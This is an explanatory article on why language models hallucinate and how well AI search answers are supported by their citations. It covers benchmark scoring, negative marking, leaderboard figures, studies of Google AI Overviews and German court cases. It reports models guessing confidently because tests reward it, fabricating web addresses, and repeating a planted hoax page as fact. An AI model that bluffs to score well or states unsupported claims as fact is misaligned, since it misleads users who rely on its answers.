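After pretraining, developers shape the base model into an assistant through post-training. To some extent, they use this stage to teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something. The second half of the argument is about what works against that effort.

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know." Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty, even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues describe two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and one that guesses whenever it is unsure. The second would score higher on almost every leaderboard.

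"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply with invented content. A language model grades several of the ten, so a confident wrong answer will sometimes be marked correct.

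OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. For every hundred questions, the older model attempted 51 more than the newer one, and got 2 more right and 49 more wrong. It would rank first on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but a penalty of 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order. OpenAI chose an example that favors its newer product, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

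The argument is weakest in linking leaderboards to how models behave. Kalai and colleagues prove in Observation 1 of their paper that guessing is the best strategy on such tests. They did not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results, and OpenAI itself writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Other pressures could also produce the habit of guessing. For instance, people who rate replies during post-training may prefer confident ones.

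There is some evidence that post-training harms calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper, blames post-training for penalizing "I don't know" as harshly as an error. The GPT-4 measurements are consistent with that explanation but don't show which part of post-training made calibration worse.

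### A penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

If the marking causes the guessing, different marking should discourage it. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a chosen threshold t the point at which answering begins to pay, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve, which gives k = t/(1 − t).

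For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The paper mistakenly prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3. A model that is exactly 75 percent sure scores an average of 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 by answering, so it loses nothing by declining. At 80 percent it gains an average of 0.2 points by answering, and at 60 percent it loses 0.6. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of zero means no penalty, which is how most benchmarks work now.

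Teachers have long used negative marking. India's engineering and medical entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues also want each question's instructions to state the confidence threshold and the penalty, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75 percent confident and how many points a wrong answer loses. They want this scoring used in the benchmarks that people already watch, because a few extra tests of honesty would have little influence beside hundreds that reward bluffing.

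If the confidence threshold is unstated, a harsher penalty for wrong answers favours more cautious models, so developers will argue for the penalty that suits their product. If it is stated, one model can be best at every threshold by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. The researchers call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and seeing whether the error rate falls as the threshold rises. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a percentage, so it can avoid sentences such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

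### Objections to the account

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, in response to several writers who consider them inevitable whatever the scoring. They point out that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Their argument is logically sound, but such a program would be useless to anyone with a new question. Theoretical work that they cite, by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, describes this tradeoff more generally. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer can therefore avoid most false answers, but only by leaving more questions unanswered.

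The remedy also assumes that a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found usable signals of this in models' written output and internal activity. OpenAI adds that recognizing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer. This argument is reasonable for questions far outside a model's knowledge, but less reassuring for half-known facts, where a confident mistake is most likely.

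Adoption is another obstacle. Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* pointed out that every major benchmark would have to change its scoring, and that these benchmarks influence billions in research funding. The researchers accept this and call the problem "socio-technical". The first developer to adopt the change would see its scores drop on the old tests while its competitors' scores stayed the same.

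Kalai and colleagues concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. An invented middle name and an invented drug dose both count as one error. "Sometime in autumn" is a better answer about Kalai's birthday than a guessed date or silence, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. They would ideally match each penalty to the real harm, which depends on the question and the person asking, but they judge that impractical for a shared test. They argue that three categories are still better than two, which seems right for comparing models but is less helpful to a company deciding how its own product should treat a medical question.

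The starting assumption that training text contains no errors draws the least objection, because relaxing it strengthens the conclusion. Real text contains falsehoods, which a model can copy as well as inventing its own.

### What search changes and what it leaves

Retrieval-augmented generation weakens the first half of the argument. A birthday that appeared once or never in the training text may be on a page the system can fetch, and the model then only has to copy it. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which adding search reduced hallucinations.

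The proof about guessing applies to any language model, with or without search, so a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess whenever a search finds no clear answer. The model can then answer from memory. This will happen most often with obscure facts, since a fact that rarely appears in training text is likely to have few web pages too. A search engine also doesn't help with counting letters.

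When search finds only some of the answers, the ones the model makes up can be harder to spot. Suppose a user asks for 100 obscure birthdays. The model finds 80 through search, copies them correctly, and guesses the other 20. Nearly all of those 20 will be wrong, but they will look exactly like the 80 that are right. Without search, nearly all 100 would have been wrong, and the user would soon have stopped asking.

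In the Tow Center's test, which CJR published in March 2025, most of the chatbots' answers were wrong. The test also recorded what the chatbots did when their searches failed. Some of the 20 publishers blocked the chatbots' crawlers, the programs that collect pages, so the researchers had not expected the chatbots to trace every news excerpt. They had expected the chatbots to decline to answer or express doubt when they could not trace one.

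The chatbots mostly answered without expressing doubt or declining. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in 15 of its 200 replies and never declined, so at least 119 of its mistakes came without any warning. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, 37 percent, and Grok 3 the highest, 94 percent. Only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Lack of permission to read the articles does not explain this, because Copilot was also the only chatbot with a known crawler that none of the publishers had blocked.

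Many of the mistakes misattributed real articles rather than inventing them. DeepSeek credited 115 of 200 excerpts to the wrong source. The links are clearer examples of fabrication. More than half of the replies from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken web addresses, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Sometimes Grok identified the right article but still made up its address. Web addresses fit the theory of Kalai and colleagues well because they follow a general pattern but end in arbitrary characters that a model cannot work out.

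These results are for products from February 2025, which their makers have since replaced. The test also cannot show why a system gave the wrong article. It may have guessed after a failed search or misread the results of a successful one.

### Accuracy and false answers in 2026

Two months after the paper appeared, Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, published a benchmark similar to the proposed remedy. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) contains factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It measures what a model can recall and whether it abstains when it cannot. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and does not penalize declining. This is equivalent to the rule above with a threshold of 50 percent.

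When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led because it hallucinated less, although Grok 4 got more questions right. A year later, scores are far higher. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision by Artificial Analysis that dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79 percent correct and a net score of 67. It answers about 12 percent of questions wrong, which is the difference between the two figures, and gives partial answers or abstains on the remaining 9 percent.

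The same leaderboard includes a "hallucination rate", a name that is easy to misread. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so it describes what the model does when it lacks the answer. For Fable 5.2 it is 12 in 21, or about 57 percent, which is more than four times the share of all its answers that are false.

The lowest hallucination rate on the board is 4 percent, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8 percent. Its name indicates that it has 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. That is very small by current standards, so the result gives some support to OpenAI's remark that a small model can know its limits. The support is limited because a model that declined every question would score zero on this measure. A low hallucination rate is useful only if the model also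 gets a decent number of answers right.

A new version of a model can be more accurate than the last and still give more false answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured, 67.2 percent, compared with 65.4 percent for Fable 5. The hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that received a wrong answer, also rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Fable 5.1 therefore gave 23.8 wrong answers per hundred questions (32.8 × 0.726), compared with 22.0 for Fable 5 (34.6 × 0.636).

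| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4 | 22.0 | 12.6 | 43.4 | −0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2 | 23.8 | 9.0 | 43.4 | −4.2 |

Fable 5.1 gives 1.8 more right answers per hundred than Fable 5, and 1.8 more wrong ones. If only right answers count, it is the better model. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the two are level, as Artificial Analysis found. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 scores higher, though both would have done better by declining every question. That last column is a little unfair, because the models weren't told about the 3-point penalty, and a behaviourally calibrated model would have declined more often if it had been told. But the column is still realistic, because an ordinary user with a serious question doesn't state a penalty either.

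The pattern is common in this year's releases. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50 percent, because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score.

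A model can give more right answers without giving more wrong ones, though. Fable 5.2 gave more right answers than Fable 5.1, and its wrong answers fell from 24 per hundred to about 12. The two models were tested on different versions of the question set, but most models score lower on the newer one, so the change of questions probably does not explain the gain. Much of the improvement must come from knowing more, since errors fell by half while the rate of answering without knowledge fell only from 73 to 57 percent. These figures measure recall from memory, so for AI search they matter most when retrieval finds nothing useful.

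## Claims that the cited pages do not support

An AI-generated answer can link to useful pages that a search finds, but the links help readers only if the pages contain the claims they are cited for. Google promises this for AI Overviews. Researchers have tested such promises by comparing answers with the linked pages. They found that the pages did not support between about a tenth and a half of the statements, depending on the product and the strictness of the test.

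### Truth and support

A claim can be true or false, and the pages cited for it may or may not support it, which gives four combinations.

| | Cited pages support it | Cited pages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*, with a link to a news report that confirms it | "The Pope is Catholic", with no link |
| **False** | A BBC podcaster won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with a link to his own hoax | The Classical Music Hall of Fame has no record of inducting Yo-Yo Ma, with a link to its list of members, which includes him |

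The Star reports that Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, tried to fool Google as an experiment. He wrote a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that does not exist and put himself first in the results. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited his victory. The answer matched the page, so anyone who followed the link would have found the same false claim there.

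Google linked to the Hall of Fame's own website, but the model wrote that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction. The site lists him among 165 inductees, so a reader could have caught the mistake by clicking the link.

Readers don't need a source for common knowledge, but when they can't judge a claim for themselves, they can't tell a true claim without support from a false one.

Some claims do not fit neatly into one category in the table. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, although it opened on 11 May 1986. Google cited a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was inexact, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Someone who checked all three would have learned that the date was in doubt, but not which year was right.

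### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of support:

- Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the world
- Citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang count each sentence as a statement, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exclude questions to the user and remarks about the system itself.

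Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first gives two benefits of cycling, a healthier heart and lower cholesterol, and links to a separate page that supports each one. The second links to a page that does not support it, and the third has no link. One of the three sentences is fully supported, so recall is 33 percent. Two of the three links count as support, so precision is 67 percent. The two cycling links count because together they support the whole sentence and neither does so alone.

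A system could raise its recall by citing every page on the web for every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply. It could also get perfect precision by putting a single correct link in a long answer, with recall close to zero. Low recall leaves readers with nothing to check, and low precision gives them links that look like evidence but don't support the claims.

The hot-dog claim would get full marks on both measures, although it is false.

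### AI search engines in 2023

Liu, Zhang and Liang applied the measures to four products in February and March 2023. They gave each product 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 percent of sentences, and 74.5 percent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

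| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat, which often gave no citations at all, pulls the average recall down a long way. The other three average 65 percent.

The raters found answers more useful when the citations were less accurate. The correlation is strong (−0.96), but it rests on four systems whose usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points, so it deserves little weight. Liu, Zhang and Liang's explanation is more convincing. A system that copies from its sources will have accurate citations whether or not the copied text answers the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution.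 A system that departs from its sources can write something that seems to answer the question better, and the raters scored usefulness before they checked any citations.

Recall also depended on the type of question. It was 63.4 percent for old Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3 percent for the All Souls essay questions. Liu, Zhang and Liang suspect that the models kept writing when the search had found no direct answer.

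### 98,020 claims from AI Overviews

The 2023 products are long out of date. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on a current product in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they took trending searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and ran each in a fresh browser from a single location in Virginia. They collected 7,583 overviews, with about eight citations each.

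The researchers then downloaded the cited pages and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split each overview into claims that each stated one fact and made sense on their own. For example, it split an overview about the 2026 National Football League draft into 13 claims about dates, venues and broadcasters. The model then compared each claim with the full text of all the pages cited in the same overview and gave it one of five labels.

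| Result | Share of claims | Example of a claim and what the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*. A news report confirms it. |
| Supported in broader terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m. One page gives that time for 2025, and another gives the usual length. |
| Omitted | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival. No page mentions AXS. |
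| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon. The pages describe a loop around it without entering orbit. |
| Conflicting sources | 1.4% | *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first feature film as director, dates from 2024. One page gives 2023 and another 2024. |

The last three rows add up to 11.0 percent before rounding, and Xu and colleagues call these claims inconsistent with their sources. This figure does not measure how many claims are false, because a claim missing from the cited page may be true, and a page that contradicts a claim may be wrong or out of date.

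The test is lenient. A claim passes even if the pages support it only loosely, as with the finishing time of the 2026 Oscars. It also passes if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if the nearest link goes to a different page. The 89 percent is therefore close to a measure of citation recall, not citation precision, except that it counts claims instead of sentences and matches them to pages more loosely.

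Two reviewers checked samples of the model's work. Of 1,379 extracted claims, 24 were faulty, but the model had missed another 273 facts. In the football example, it left out ESPN, the first broadcaster on the list. The reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts on support, and in the other two the model had overstated the support. The model had judged the claim supported in only 40 of those 100 verdicts, compared with 89 percent of the full set. If one in 40 such verdicts were wrong, the overall rate of unsupported claims would rise by about 2 points.

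### Reasons the true rate may be lower

Other features of the method push the 11 percent up. The researchers did not download posts or videos from platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which often block automated visitors. If Google took a claim from a YouTube video, the claim would probably count as omitted.

Xu and colleagues found that 5,658 of the 9,449 omitted or contradicted claims were in overviews that cited at least one such platform. They assumed that the missing posts and videos supported all of these, which left 3,791 claims. Adding the 1,367 claims on which the sources conflict gives 5,158, or about 5.3 percent of all claims, which they treat as a minimum.

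The assumption is too generous for contradicted claims. If a video supports a claim but another cited page contradicts it, the claim still belongs in the 11 percent. If the missing material removes only omitted claims from that figure, about 6.7 percent remain.

The cited pages supported only 48 percent of claims in the Climate category, which includes weather searches. Google took temperatures and wind speeds from live data, and the figures had changed by the time the researchers' crawler reached the weather sites, often hours or days later. A correct answer could therefore appear unsupported. Searches about school closures had the same problem to a lesser extent.

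The Climate category has only 128 overviews. If they were of average length, leaving them out would lower the overall rate from 11.0 to about 10.3 percent. The 5.3 percent floor is not separately adjusted for live data, so the true rate could be slightly lower.

In every category except Climate, the cited pages supported between 85.9 percent of claims (shopping) and 94.8 percent (health), after Xu and colleagues excluded searches for live information from three of these categories. Politics and science were also near the top, at 93.7 and 91.8 percent. The researchers link the pattern to the amount of authoritative text on each subject, and suggest that Google may apply stricter requirements where mistakes are dangerous.

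The health result is based on only 74 overviews and covers only whether the cited pages support the claims. An overview can make only supported claims and still leave out what a patient most needs to know. Omissions were the main fault that Agnoli and colleagues found in health overviews.

### Unsupported claims cluster in some answers

The overviews in this study contained 12.9 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 11 percent chance of lacking support, 22 percent of overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported (0.89¹³). The actual share of fully supported overviews was almost twice as high, at 41.9 percent.

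Part of the difference arises because the overviews vary in length. They ranged from no claims to 64, and short ones are much more likely to have no unsupported claims. Suppose that half had 4 claims and half had 22, which also averages 13. If errors were independent, 63 percent of the short overviews and 8 percent of the long ones would be fully supported, or about 35 percent overall.

The rest of the difference suggests that unsupported claims cluster in particular answers. In 205 overviews, or one in 37, the cited pages supported fewer than half the claims. If errors were independent, that would happen in about one in 5,500 overviews with 13 claims. Some of the 205 are probably weather reports, and short overviews would fall below half more often by chance. But retrieval would also be expected to cause clustering, since one bad set of pages can leave most of an answer unsupported.

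This means that fewer answers contain an unsupported claim than the rate per claim suggests, though 58 percent still do. It also gives readers who find one unsupported claim good reason to check the rest of the answer.

### How the cited pages compare with the link list

Xu and colleagues also compared the quality of the pages cited in Google's overviews with that of the pages in its search results. They used an existing index that combines several sets of ratings of news sites into a score from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The pages cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the first page of results from the same searches.

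Much of that gap seems to come from material that users post, mainly on social and video platforms. Such material made up 14 percent of the overviews' citations but 41 percent of first-page links.

On this index, however, the overviews' sources were no more credible than the top three results, so someone who normally opens only the first few links would not get better sources from the overview. The index covers only 60 percent of the overviews' citations and 49 percent of the first-page links. When the researchers used a different index, which estimates reliability from how news sites link to one another, they found no significant difference even between the overviews' sources and the full first page.

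Aral and colleagues concluded that generated answers rely more on low-credibility sources than search results do, while Xu and colleagues found the opposite. The choice of ratings does not explain the disagreement, because the overviews still relied less on such sources when Xu and colleagues applied ratings from the same provider, Media Bias/Fact Check, to their own data. The disagreement could be due to the teams' different queries or to changes in the product since the earlier data were collected.

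Nearly 30 percent of the domains that the overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results. Citations from outside the first page scored slightly higher for credibility (0.758 against 0.724), so Google was not filling gaps with less credible material. But these citations do not fit Google's statement that "top web results" back up the overviews, if that means the results the user sees.

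### Why good sources did not ensure faithful claims

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of a source was largely independent of whether it supported the claims citing it. A model can misread a reputable page or add something from memory. The Decoder reported that Google, when asked to name the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, found the right tourism website but gave the Neuse instead of the Little River.

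Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, found a similar separation in ten models from five companies, all with web search. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask each other about subjects such as medicine, law and programming, and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. In 30.6 percent of cases the answer misrepresented the page, usually by attributing to it something it did not contain. In 27.1 percent the page was an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog cited in answer to a medical question.

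If a single weakness caused both failures, they would tend to occur in the same citations. The researchers tested this and included a third, rarer failure, in which the page's purpose doesn't match the user's (for instance, an advertisement cited for a factual question). All three occurred together in 0.42 percent of citations, which is the rate expected if the failures were independent (0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051).

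Models that made one of the two main errors less often tended to make the other more often, and none of the ten did well on both. Only 8.0 percent of citations from OpenAI's GPT-5 led to unsuitable pages, but 42.3 percent misrepresented the source. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1 and 12.3 percent, respectively.

Seo and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the companies' search systems, because models from the same company had similar results. Another possible reason is that a model can reuse sentences from a blog post on the exact question but has to apply the general rule in an official page itself. Their data do not settle this. The researchers could retrieve only 58 percent of the cited addresses, and a small language model, GPT-4o mini, made all the judgements, though it agreed well with people on samples of 200.

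A developer who restricts a model to reputable sites will reduce citations of unreliable pages, but may not reduce claims that the cited pages do not support. Readers who see a government address beside a sentence likewise have good reason to trust the page, but only weak evidence that it supports the sentence.

### More accurate answers with weaker support

The accuracy of a product's answers and how well the cited pages support them can also move in opposite directions. In April 2026, *The New York Times* published an analysis of AI Overviews that it had commissioned from Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models. Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the answers to the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

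The share of overviews that were correct rose from 85 to 91 percent. But the share of correct overviews whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37 to 56 percent, according to the newspaper's article as reprinted by The Star. The share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54 percent (0.85 × 0.63) to 40 percent (0.91 × 0.44).

Oumi's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), instead gives the 37 and 56 percent as shares of all overviews, right or wrong, on 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. On that basis, the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent.

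The drop is 14 percentage points either way. Among the 158 questions, the number fell from about 82 to 60, a change that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. But the questions were not randomly selected, because Oumi kept only those for which every link pointed to a specific passage it could find. Of the larger set of 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could assess, 39 percent were correct and fully supported.

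Webb suggests that newer models which reason before answering may hallucinate more. Gemini 3 may also have learned more in training, and so give correct answers that the linked passages don't fully support. Longer answers could contribute too, because each extra claim might be unsupported, and one unsupported claim is enough to disqualify an overview.

The sources supported about 68 percent of all claims in overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with roughly half in those that answered it wrongly. Support for a claim is therefore some evidence that the overview's answer is correct, but not proof.

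Overall, Oumi found support for 67 percent of claims, compared with 89 percent in the study by Xu and colleagues. SimpleQA's questions are harder than trending searches, and the two teams used different standards. Oumi compared claims with the passages that the links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A claim supported only by a sentence two paragraphs below the linked passage could therefore count as supported in the study by Xu and colleagues but not in Oumi's. Oumi's standard is closer to what a user sees after clicking a link and reading only the highlighted text.

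*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes a Google spokesperson who rejected the analysis because it "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" known for errors, and because the questions don't reflect what people search for. The last objection is partly right. SimpleQA includes only questions that had made one of OpenAI's older models hallucinate, so the 9 percent error rate probably overstates the rate for everyday searches. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, called the objection "somewhat valid" but told Ortiz that outside tests are crucial because companies have a conflict of interest.

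Webb replies to the concern about errors in the benchmark that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 points of their scores on Google's own corrected version. This is only partly reassuring, since 3 points would be a third of the reported error rate. Oumi checked a small sample of the AI graders' verdicts by hand, including 25 accurate overviews, and found few mistakes. A sample that small can rule out a very unreliable grader but not a moderately biased one. Oumi also has a commercial interest, because the grader that checked whether cited pages supported the answers is a version of a product it promotes.

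These objections apply more to the accuracy figures than to the fall in how often the cited pages supported the claims. Oumi compared the same questions in both rounds, and a wrong entry in the answer key doesn't affect whether a page supports a claim. A flawed grader could distort this comparison only if it treated Gemini 3's writing differently from Gemini 2's.

Google has since told publishers more about its own checks in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a new page of guidance for website owners. It covers how Google selects links, how it checks that answers and links are accurate, and what publishers can do if it misattributes their content. Schwartz (2026) reported on the page in November 2026 in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Xu and colleagues want Google to also publish performance targets for each category and give independent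 auditors the data to test them.

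## False answers built from real sources, and who is liable

An answer can be false even when every page it draws on is genuine and accurate. The model may pick the wrong passage, omit a sentence that qualifies it, or combine two unrelated passages. A list of links mostly avoids such errors because it keeps the pages separate. When the false statement appears only in the answer, the person it harms can complain only to the company that runs the system. Since 2025, German courts have had to decide whether that company is liable.

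### Two people or companies merged into one

Until June 2026, a German doctor was a professor and chief physician at a university hospital. In August, a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode displayed when someone searched for his name with the word *Freistellung* (release from duties). The answer described a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment court cases. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the lawyer Pfitzer (2026) reports that these events all involved a different former professor.

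A list of links for the same search would probably have included news reports about the other man. If a report named him, the reader could have seen at once that it was about someone else. But German newspapers often withhold a defendant's name. A reader of such a report might have wondered whether the unnamed professor was the doctor, but would have known that this was a guess.

Retrieval makes it easy to combine facts about two different people or companies as if they were one, because a passage taken from its page may mention only "the professor" or "the company", without the name.

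In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publishing group's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the alleged scam and advised readers what to do. According to the Munich regional court's judgment, LG München I (2026), the overview connected the publishers with other companies they have no link to. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publishers.

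The judges thought an ordinary list of links would probably not have included the law firm's article for this search. If it had, the reader would have seen a warning about another business.

### Jokes and complaints stated as fact

In May 2024, shortly after AI Overviews became available to everyone in the United States, users shared answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Within weeks, Google explained that hardly anyone had ever searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" and that hardly any serious page discussed the question. The overview had relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, where Google said it had picked up "sarcastic or troll-y content".

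Google concluded that AI Overviews do not generally hallucinate, and that their mistakes come from misreading the query, misreading the language of a page, or a shortage of good information. That explanation is correct but incomplete for the answer that recommended eating rocks. The source page did recommend eating rocks, so the claim was supported. But the answer left out that the article was a joke, which was the most important fact about the page.

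With a list of links, someone asking about the pizza would have opened a forum thread and seen the joke among the other replies. The advice about rocks is a weaker example in favor of the list, because the result would have appeared under the name of a geology company, which makes the advice look more respectable. Readers would have had to open the article to recognize the joke, though most adults would have needed only a few lines.

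Google responded with more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire, on user-generated content and on when overviews appear. It reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million queries that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it doesn't measure how often overviews are wrong. AI answers can repeat claims from a deliberately planted page as fact, just as they can with a joke, and this happened with the hoax about the hot-dog championship.

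Opinions and complaints can lose their labels too. The overview about the Munich publishers also stated that they ignored written enquiries, failed to unlock digital content that customers had bought, and demanded money from people who had already paid. Google told the court that customers make such complaints on review sites and in forums. If that is where the statements came from, the system had turned the grievances of unknown individuals into a plain description of the company. A list of links would have led to the review sites, where a reader could see how many people complained, how many did not, and what the company replied. (Google said that the company always posted the same standard reply, which is also useful for a customer to know.)

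### Lost qualifications, old pages and flattened disputes

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected an application by plastic surgeons who objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges did so because the summary was "ultimately not false" when read in full. It could still mislead someone who stopped after the disputed sentence, and the surgeons would have had a stronger case if the model had left out the rest. An extract in a list of search results may also omit a qualification, but the reader can find it on the linked page.

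Dates are another kind of qualification. For example, the finishing time Google gave for the 2026 Oscars matched a page about the 2025 ceremony. A list of links would probably have shown that page with the year in its title or extract. Someone might still have used it to estimate when the 2026 ceremony would end, but they would have known they were estimating.

When pages disagree, a summary can present one side as settled. It can also make the opposite mistake and present a baseless claim as one side of a respectable debate. Three researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, found examples of this in Google's overviews. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes a week of searches in January 2026 on "chemtrails" and "15-minute cities". The first is the belief that the trails behind aircraft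 are part of a programme to modify the weather. The second is an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists take for a plan to monitor and control residents.

The researchers used neutral search terms and terms a believer might use, such as "15 minute city segregation". They compared the overviews, the sources cited and the ordinary results. The overviews mostly rejected the conspiracy theories, though often with little more than the word "misinformation". But 12.5 percent of the overviews about 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One presented the claim about control as a concern of "critics", and described their backlash as "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance".

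Google did better on chemtrails, probably because the theory is older. Researchers criticised Google's results for it in 2015, and the company then moved the worst ones down. A new theory has had less of this attention, and fewer pages may refute it.

Believers' search terms also produced noticeably different summaries. Hu and colleagues had found no sign that the tone of overviews about baby care followed the tone of the question, but a word such as "segregation" changes which pages match as well as the tone. A Google spokesperson told the news site The Conversation that overviews "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". A query that uses a conspiracy theory's terms will therefore match some content that comes from the theory.

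The lists of links for the believers' searches also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. But a user would have seen that a video came from a named channel, while the overview was an even-handed paragraph with no visible author. The 12.5 percent comes from one topic and one week, so it should not be used as a rate for conspiracy theories in general.

### How journalists graded answers about the news

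News reports combine most of these hazards, since they age quickly, quote people who disagree, and appear beside satire and comment. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a test of how AI assistants handle news. According to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

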